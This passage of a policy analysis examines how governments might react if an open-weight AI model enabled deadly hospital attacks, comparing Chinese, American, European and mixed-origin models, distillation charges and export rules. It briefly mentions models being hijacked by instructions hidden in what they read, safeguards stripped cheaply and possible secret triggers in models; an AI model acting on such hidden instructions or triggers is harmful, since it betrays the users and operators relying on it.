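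In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of collecting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies also describe shared premium subscriptions and software that switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one.

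Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to R1 and an earlier model, V3. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. They also conclude that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, three in June before the export order and 15 in July. Moonshot could have used that data late in training, but it cannot have built the whole model on it. Ball, according to Uren, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert also thought its effect was overstated. These doubts do not refute the basic charge, which Anthropic's disclosures about fraudulent accounts support.

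The agencies made three immediate recommendations, all voluntary, to American AI companies rather than to the businesses that use Chinese models. They advised the companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

After a disaster, the distillation charge would give politicians a powerful story that a Chinese company had stolen American technology and criminals had used it against Americans. That story would strengthen the case for sanctions and the bill against distillation. But if the dangerous skill really came from an American model, lawmakers could also ask why its developer had missed millions of suspicious requests, and order every closed developer to check its customers more thoroughly.

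### The House report and the Huawei comparison

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report of about 50 pages with a separate classified annex. The committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

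The committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees do not appear to accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

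They first find that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy but hard to track. They attribute the models' wide use to price, ease of customisation and the lack of an equally good American alternative. They also conclude that much of China's progress came from American models, that Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary tests may miss some of the security risks.

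The committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small and rural phone carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI's drones had also become common among police forces, farmers and power grid operators by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because anyone can rename one and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

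The comparison is fair about hidden copies but less convincing about dependence. A phone carrier needs the manufacturer for spare parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded Qwen can run it indefinitely without Alibaba. Replacing the model behind a customer-service assistant requires testing, perhaps for months, but no physical work on equipment. The precedent is more useful as a clue to what Congress would do. Congress responded to Huawei by restricting purchases and paying for removal, without requiring American companies to get a licence to build phone equipment.

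On cyber risk, the committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind. Their main example is Zhipu's latest model, which Anthropic judged comparable at building exploits to its own Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. By that measure the American lead has shrunk by only a month, but a short lag is still dangerous if criminals can strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars, as the committees estimate.

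The committees most alarmed by Chinese open-weight models want the United States to publish more of its own. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight AI initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The main proposals do not include a licence for publishing weights.

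A bill advancing in Congress in September took the same approach. It would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both House chairmen are Republicans and will lose their posts when Democrats take control in January 2027, so other people may decide what happens to their recommendations. But members of both parties are suspicious of Chinese technology, as the bill against distillation shows.

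### What was in force by December 2026

By early December, the federal government had threatened Chinese developers far more often than it had restricted their models.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | Public employees in places such as Texas, New York State and Australia | Introduced in early 2025 |
| Exclusion of DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | The US military | Law since December 2025 |
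| Entity List | Anyone who exports controlled technology to a listed developer | Zhipu listed since January 2025; officials threatened further listings in July 2026 |
| Sanctions or a hosting ban | American cloud companies and other business partners | Considered in July 2026, apparently not adopted |
| Advisory on distillation | American AI developers | Published in September 2026; voluntary |
| Exclusion from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommended by two House committees in November 2026 |
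| Bill to promote American open models | Developers and users | Advancing in September 2026; apparently not yet law |
| Licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 |

No federal rule appears to stop an ordinary American company from downloading, running or hosting a Chinese open-weight model.

The chip rule was the most important new restriction. According to Just Security, Kratsios had said Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. The rule targets the second route, in which a Chinese company rents computing power abroad. It applies whether or not the company plans to publish the weights.

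### Why the pressure falls on Americans

Because American officials cannot easily give orders to Moonshot, they turn to American users, hosts and chip exporters, and to the labs whose models Moonshot may have copied. The White House's voluntary review framework is no substitute for such orders, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

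Hosting companies are probably the easiest to pressure. Few companies have enough chips to run a model as large as K3 themselves, so most have to rent access from a host. K3's licence also requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A contract with a Chinese company is the kind of transaction sanctions normally cover, whereas a free download may be exempt. Sanctions could therefore stop a large American host from offering K3 without stopping Airbnb from running the Qwen models it already has.

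A broader tool is the supply-chain programme that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky. In January 2025 the department used it to prohibit certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests a similar rule for AI, with test results determining which models and uses it covers. After a disaster, officials might skip the tests. A rule based on nationality alone would be quicker to write, and it would cover later Chinese models as well as the one the attackers had used.

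### Would a ban on use stop attackers?

The South Korean case supports Amodei's objection that attackers are unlikely to be lawful American businesses. An American ban on using Chinese models would not have stopped the attacker, whose server was in Hong Kong, but it would have taken a useful tool from defenders such as Hugging Face.

Supporters of restrictions also worry about Chinese models running inside the victim's own systems. Just Security cites CrowdStrike's finding that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Government testers found Chinese models unusually easy to hijack through instructions hidden in the material they read. A company that lets such a model write its software or handle its email could be easier to break into, whatever tools the attacker uses. A ban on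 using Chinese models would remove that weakness.

The evidence for deliberate sabotage is thin. CrowdStrike's result could be an accidental effect of training a model to follow the party line. A company can reduce the danger by checking the code, as it should with any model. The committees' warning that ordinary tests may miss hidden behaviour is harder to answer, because no test can prove that a model has no secret trigger. But the same problem applies to every model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, including closed American ones. A Chinese model differs in that its government might have a motive to plant such a trigger, and that may be reason enough to be cautious about using one in a power grid.

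Dependence on Chinese models is also a limited argument for a ban. Chinese developers could raise prices, change their licences or stop publishing, leaving American users with models that slowly fell behind. A ban would make those users give up the models at once to avoid the risk of losing access to better ones later. That could still make sense for a water company, which would rather change suppliers on a schedule than in a crisis, but the risk is a weak reason to stop a start-up from running a free model that it could replace next month.

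The two kinds of danger would lead to different arguments after a disaster. If a hospital's own Chinese model had leaked its passwords, a ban on such models in hospitals would be an obvious remedy. If foreign criminals had used a private copy to break in, the same ban would do little to prevent another attack. Congress might well pass it anyway, because the House committees have already recommended something close to it. Either way, the United States would not have restricted open release, since American developers could still publish weights.

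### Beijing's own export limits

Only the Chinese government can readily stop a Chinese company from publishing its next model, and in 2026 it began considering when to do so. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported on July 7 that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others over the previous month. The officials, led by the Ministry of Commerce, discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

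Beijing also has good reasons to keep open releases going. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that open release partly makes up for this because developers around the world improve the models. Open release also wins users abroad. Uren recounts that Zhipu's product director said in late 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

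The plan China's government announced on October 16 was milder than the July reports had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a republished Reuters report, explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Installing a restricted model on overseas servers, however, would count as an export. The plan is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's hosted models.

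The draft is lenient on open release. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), state news agency Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation, companies that publish restricted AI technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they applied. Anything already public would be exempt. But the draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI. The ministry's spokesperson warned that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure if "non-state actors" obtained it.

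The public could comment until November 15, and China had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, stating the recipient, destination and intended use. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration informs the government of a company's export plans, but it is not a licence that officials can refuse.

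### What a disaster might change in Beijing

If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, Beijing could tighten it quickly. The ministry could stop granting automatic licences for open release, or decide that a model with strong hacking capabilities counts as prohibited malicious-code technology. Either restriction would apply before publication and bind the company that trained the model.

Uren doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate the publication of powerful models whose safeguards can be removed. An attack on Chinese hospitals or banks would probably end that tolerance. An attack on Americans would be more awkward for Beijing, because a sudden restriction could look like an admission of responsibility. The draft catalogue came out nine days after CrowdStrike linked the South Korean thefts to DeepSeek's model, but officials had been discussing controls since June, so the timing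 is weak evidence that the thefts prompted it. Beijing could also restrict releases discreetly, by approving them more slowly and citing its own security.

If China restricted open release, the forecast would be harder to judge. Suppose the victims were American, the United States banned Chinese models from infrastructure, and China stopped its companies from publishing their best weights. The forecast would fail its test because the affected country had not restricted open release. But the disaster would still have led to a release restriction, imposed by the country that publishes the most capable open-weight models.

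Joint testing is possible but looks some way off. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. A month later, China's commerce ministry called for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. The two governments don't appear to have agreed to test models together. American testers can already examine published Chinese weights without permission, as the assessment of K3 showed, so a joint scheme would add most if it covered models before release. Companies in both countries would then have to show their best unpublished work to a rival government.

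The incident channel could be useful sooner. After an attack, American investigators could use it to ask Beijing for a Chinese reseller's logs and customer records, which they would otherwise struggle to get. If China handed them over, the White House would have a reason to seek shared rules on the most dangerous models. If China refused, that would strengthen the case for sanctions and a ban on use.

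## What if the model were American, European or of mixed origin?

If the model were American, the US government would have the direct authority it lacks over Moonshot or Zhipu. Congress could summon the developer's executives, victims could sue the company, and the Commerce Department could require the company to get a licence before publishing its next model. A restriction on open release would be easiest to enforce against an American developer. But officials might be less willing to impose one, because they have encouraged American companies to publish weights since 2025.

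### What an American developer could face

Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Its licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, even in commercial products, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy (Paul, 2026). Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on the company's private coding tasks, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Opus 4.8. The best closed model scored 85.3.

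Anthropic had found that both of those older models could reproduce the work behind the June export order on Fable 5, which was issued after a report by Amazon's researchers. Ergo might be able to do the same, although coding scores are only a rough guide to hacking skill. The Commerce Department does not appear to have tried to stop Ergo's release.

After a disaster, the department could send Amazon a letter like the one Anthropic received, covering Ergo's successor while its weights were still private. Victims could also sue for negligence. The developer would answer that a criminal caused the harm, and courts often accept that defence unless the company could have foreseen the crime. Safety tests showing that users could easily remove the safeguards might then count against the developer, so liability without a duty to test could discourage careful testing. A lawsuit would also take years,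 and a closed developer whose model had helped an attacker could face a similar claim.

State safety law might not cover the model. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 calculations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time, so reaching the threshold would have taken about 300 trillion tokens. Developers that disclose a figure have usually reported tens of trillions of tokens. Further training adds to the total, but Ergo is probably below the threshold.

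### When Chinese military researchers used Llama

An earlier case involved an American open-weight model and a hostile user. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 1, 2024) covers a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's leading research academy. They had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare jamming strategies.

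It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Meta's Joelle Pineau called "a drop in the ocean". The researchers did not say whether the army had put the tool into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

The report fed a debate in Washington about whether companies such as Meta should publish their models at all. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) acknowledged that open models helped innovation but warned about foreign militaries using them. Others were less alarmed, including the Foundation for American Innovation, which published *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?*, and William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

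Meta said that the Chinese army's use of Llama was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its terms. Within days, it made Llama available to the US military (Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*). Meta could then argue that open release helped American defence as well as posing a risk to it.

No federal limit on publishing weights appears to have followed. Less than three months later, the Biden administration wrote an export control on model weights that exempted published ones. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still criticised international forums for paying too little attention to regulating military uses of open-source AI.

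In the ChatBIT case, misuse by a rival army was not enough to make Washington restrict an American developer. But nobody had died, and the model was small and already old. Officials might react differently to an attack on American hospitals.

### Official support for American open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it federal policy to create a supportive environment for open models, while leaving developers to choose between open and closed release. One reason was that open models could become global standards, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. The plan also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, which leaves some room for a later exception to that policy.

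After a disaster, defenders of open release would warn that restrictions would let China dominate open models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that stopping American releases would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push users abroad towards Chinese models. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 200,000 derivatives. The article concedes that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue.

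The market-share argument is stronger against a general ban than against a narrow licensing rule. If the rule covered only models with dangerous hacking or biological skills, companies could still publish the models that most businesses need. Supporters of openness would reply that the threshold could be lowered over time, and that the most capable models are the ones that attract users. But the argument would sound weak to victims' families after an attack that used an American model.

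Some of the people most worried about China would probably also oppose a ban. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that the November House report was important because it explained the danger of the United States not competing seriously in low-cost open models. A ban on American releases would make that problem worse.

### Mistral Large 4 and the EU AI Act

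In Europe, the Commission could act without a new law. Its first case might involve Mistral, a French company that published the weights of its Large 4 model on October 29, 2026. Large 4 trails the best Chinese open-weight models in general ability but is close to them in some security work. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws, against 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model used in the South Korean bank attacks.

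The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer calculations as having systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

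Large 4 probably exceeds the threshold. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months. If each chip had a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second and averaged a third of that, training took about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations. This estimate is rough, but the total would be below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than a fifth of their top speed.

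Large 4 might not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not treat a licence as open-source if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. Companies selling access to hosted models need a separate licence from Mistral before using Large 4 commercially (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

A developer whose model has systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Closed developers have the same duties, but some of these duties work poorly for open weights. Protecting the weights from theft does little once anyone can download them, and Mistral cannot detect an incident on a server it does not know about.

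If the Commission found a serious risk, it could require Mistral to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Mistral refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral could take down the model's page and tell known customers to stop using the model, but it could not recover private copies.

Mistral's own statements could cause it trouble after an attack. It says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, the highest rate it has measured for an open model. At release, as Cornelißen reports, it also acknowledged that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems, and promised to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Investigators would ask why the company had not finished that work before releasing the model.

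European governments might have to answer a similar question. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before publishing the weights. Officials who had seen the model early and raised no objection would have reason to blame the attacker or the victims' defences.

They would also be reluctant to lose the model. Mistral advertises Large 4 as trained entirely on European infrastructure, and Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the company presents open release as a way to help France gain AI sovereignty. A withdrawal order would damage the main European alternative to American and Chinese models, so the Commission might prefer to demand better tests and safeguards for the next version.

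The Commission could use the same power to order the removal of Large 4 or a closed model, so stricter EU rules for published weights alone would be better evidence for the forecast than a takedown order. The US government would have fewer options against Mistral than against Moonshot, because the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers apply to technology linked to foreign adversaries, and France is not one. It could still stop its own agencies from using the model.

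### How a model gets more than one origin

A company can take a Chinese open-weight model, train it further in the United States and run it on servers in a third country. The finished model still contains an altered version of the Chinese weights, and an investigator may find similarities by comparing the two. Distillation, which trains a new model on an older one's outputs, leaves less evidence because the new model has its own weights. Investigators would need the older model's logs or distinctive patterns in the new model's output.

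One documented example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor chose after comparing several possible base models on its own tests. Cursor continued training it on a large, mostly code dataset, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and receives rewards for good results. This last stage adjusted all the model's parameters.

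Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, an outside developer found an internal name that referred to Kimi, and a Cursor co-founder then admitted the omission. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised through a partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, an American hosting company.

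Cursor's defenders could fairly describe Composer as mostly American. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president's estimate that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the next version has the same base but that 85% of its computing went into Cursor's additional training. However, these measures of effort do not show which stage gave the model a particular skill.

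The Commission's guidelines use computing power to decide who is responsible. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor estimates that its work on Composer 2 took about three times as much computing power as training the base model, so it would have a provider's duties in Europe. Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third, so the original developer would remain responsible.

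A rule could also fail to cover models like Composer. Cursor sells access to Composer and does not appear to publish its weights, so requiring a licence to publish weights would not affect it, even though it was built from a published model. A ban on Chinese models might or might not cover it, depending on how much further training a model needed before it no longer counted as Chinese.

Political pressure has already had some effect. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor's developer told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but gave no timetable. Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so it may soon have a replacement. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though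 it could replace most others almost immediately.

The host may be in yet another country. Constantin also describes criticism in India of Sarvam, a laboratory that received backing to build a national model and then began reselling DeepSeek's. If an attacker used such a service, an Indian company would hold the records, but the weights would have come from China.

### Who would blame whom?

If criminals attacked hospitals with a published model that had a history like Composer's, the Chinese developer could say that an American company had added the dangerous skill. The American company could blame the Chinese base model and say that it had only taught the model to program. A closed American laboratory might claim that the Chinese developer had stolen the skill through distillation. The host could say that it had not trained the model.

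Investigators could settle part of this argument by giving the base model and the derivative the same attack tasks, with safeguards removed from both. If the base did as well as the derivative, the American training probably added little. If only the derivative succeeded, the ability probably came from the further training, although that training might have brought out a weaker ability already in the base. The claim about distillation would be harder to check, because the laboratory making the accusation would hold most of the evidence.

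Such tests could take weeks, and politicians would choose a nationality for the model sooner. American politicians would probably call it Chinese, since both parties already distrust Chinese technology and a ban on Chinese base models would burden American developers less than a licence requirement for all open releases. American start-ups that build on Chinese models would be the main exception. Chinese officials would have an equally obvious interest in calling the model American.

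### One attack, four origins

In the hypothetical attack below, a criminal group uses a private copy of an open-weight model to shut down hospital computers in several American and European cities, and patients die. Only the model's origin changes from one entry to the next. The entries are inferences from the laws and past cases.

| Origin of the model | Whom governments could order to act | Likely first binding measure | Likely opponents | Would closed developers get new duties? |
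|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | American agencies, contractors and hosts; only Beijing could readily order the developer to act | A US ban on the model, or on Chinese models generally, in federal systems and contract work | Companies that run Chinese models, cloud providers and some security teams | Not at first; perhaps later a duty to detect distillation |
| American | The developer itself, as well as American hosts | A Commerce Department order requiring a licence before the developer publishes its next model | Chip makers, start-ups and officials who fear Chinese dominance | Not from the order; quite possibly from a later law |
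| European | The developer, through the European Commission | A Commission order to strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model | The developer's home government and European companies that rely on the model | No new duties, but perhaps stricter enforcement of those they already have |
| Mixed: Chinese base, American further training, Indian host | The American company that retrained the model, and American hosts | A US ban on models with a Chinese base in federal systems and contract work | American companies that build on Chinese models | Perhaps, if investigators found that the skill came from distillation |

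The American case is the only one in which the likely first measure would clearly restrict open release and leave closed developers alone. It is also the least certain prediction, because the United States has never stopped an American company from publishing a model's weights. The nearest precedent, the June order to Anthropic, concerned closed models. If the administration hesitated to restrict an American open model it favoured, the first binding rule might come from Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would put duties on closed developers too.

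For the mixed model, the result would depend on how early officials learned that it was built on a Chinese base. If the first reports named only the American company that had published the finished version, Washington might treat the case like the American one and require a licence for that company's next release. If officials learned of the Chinese base a week later, they would have an easier target, and the company would have a reason to direct them to it.
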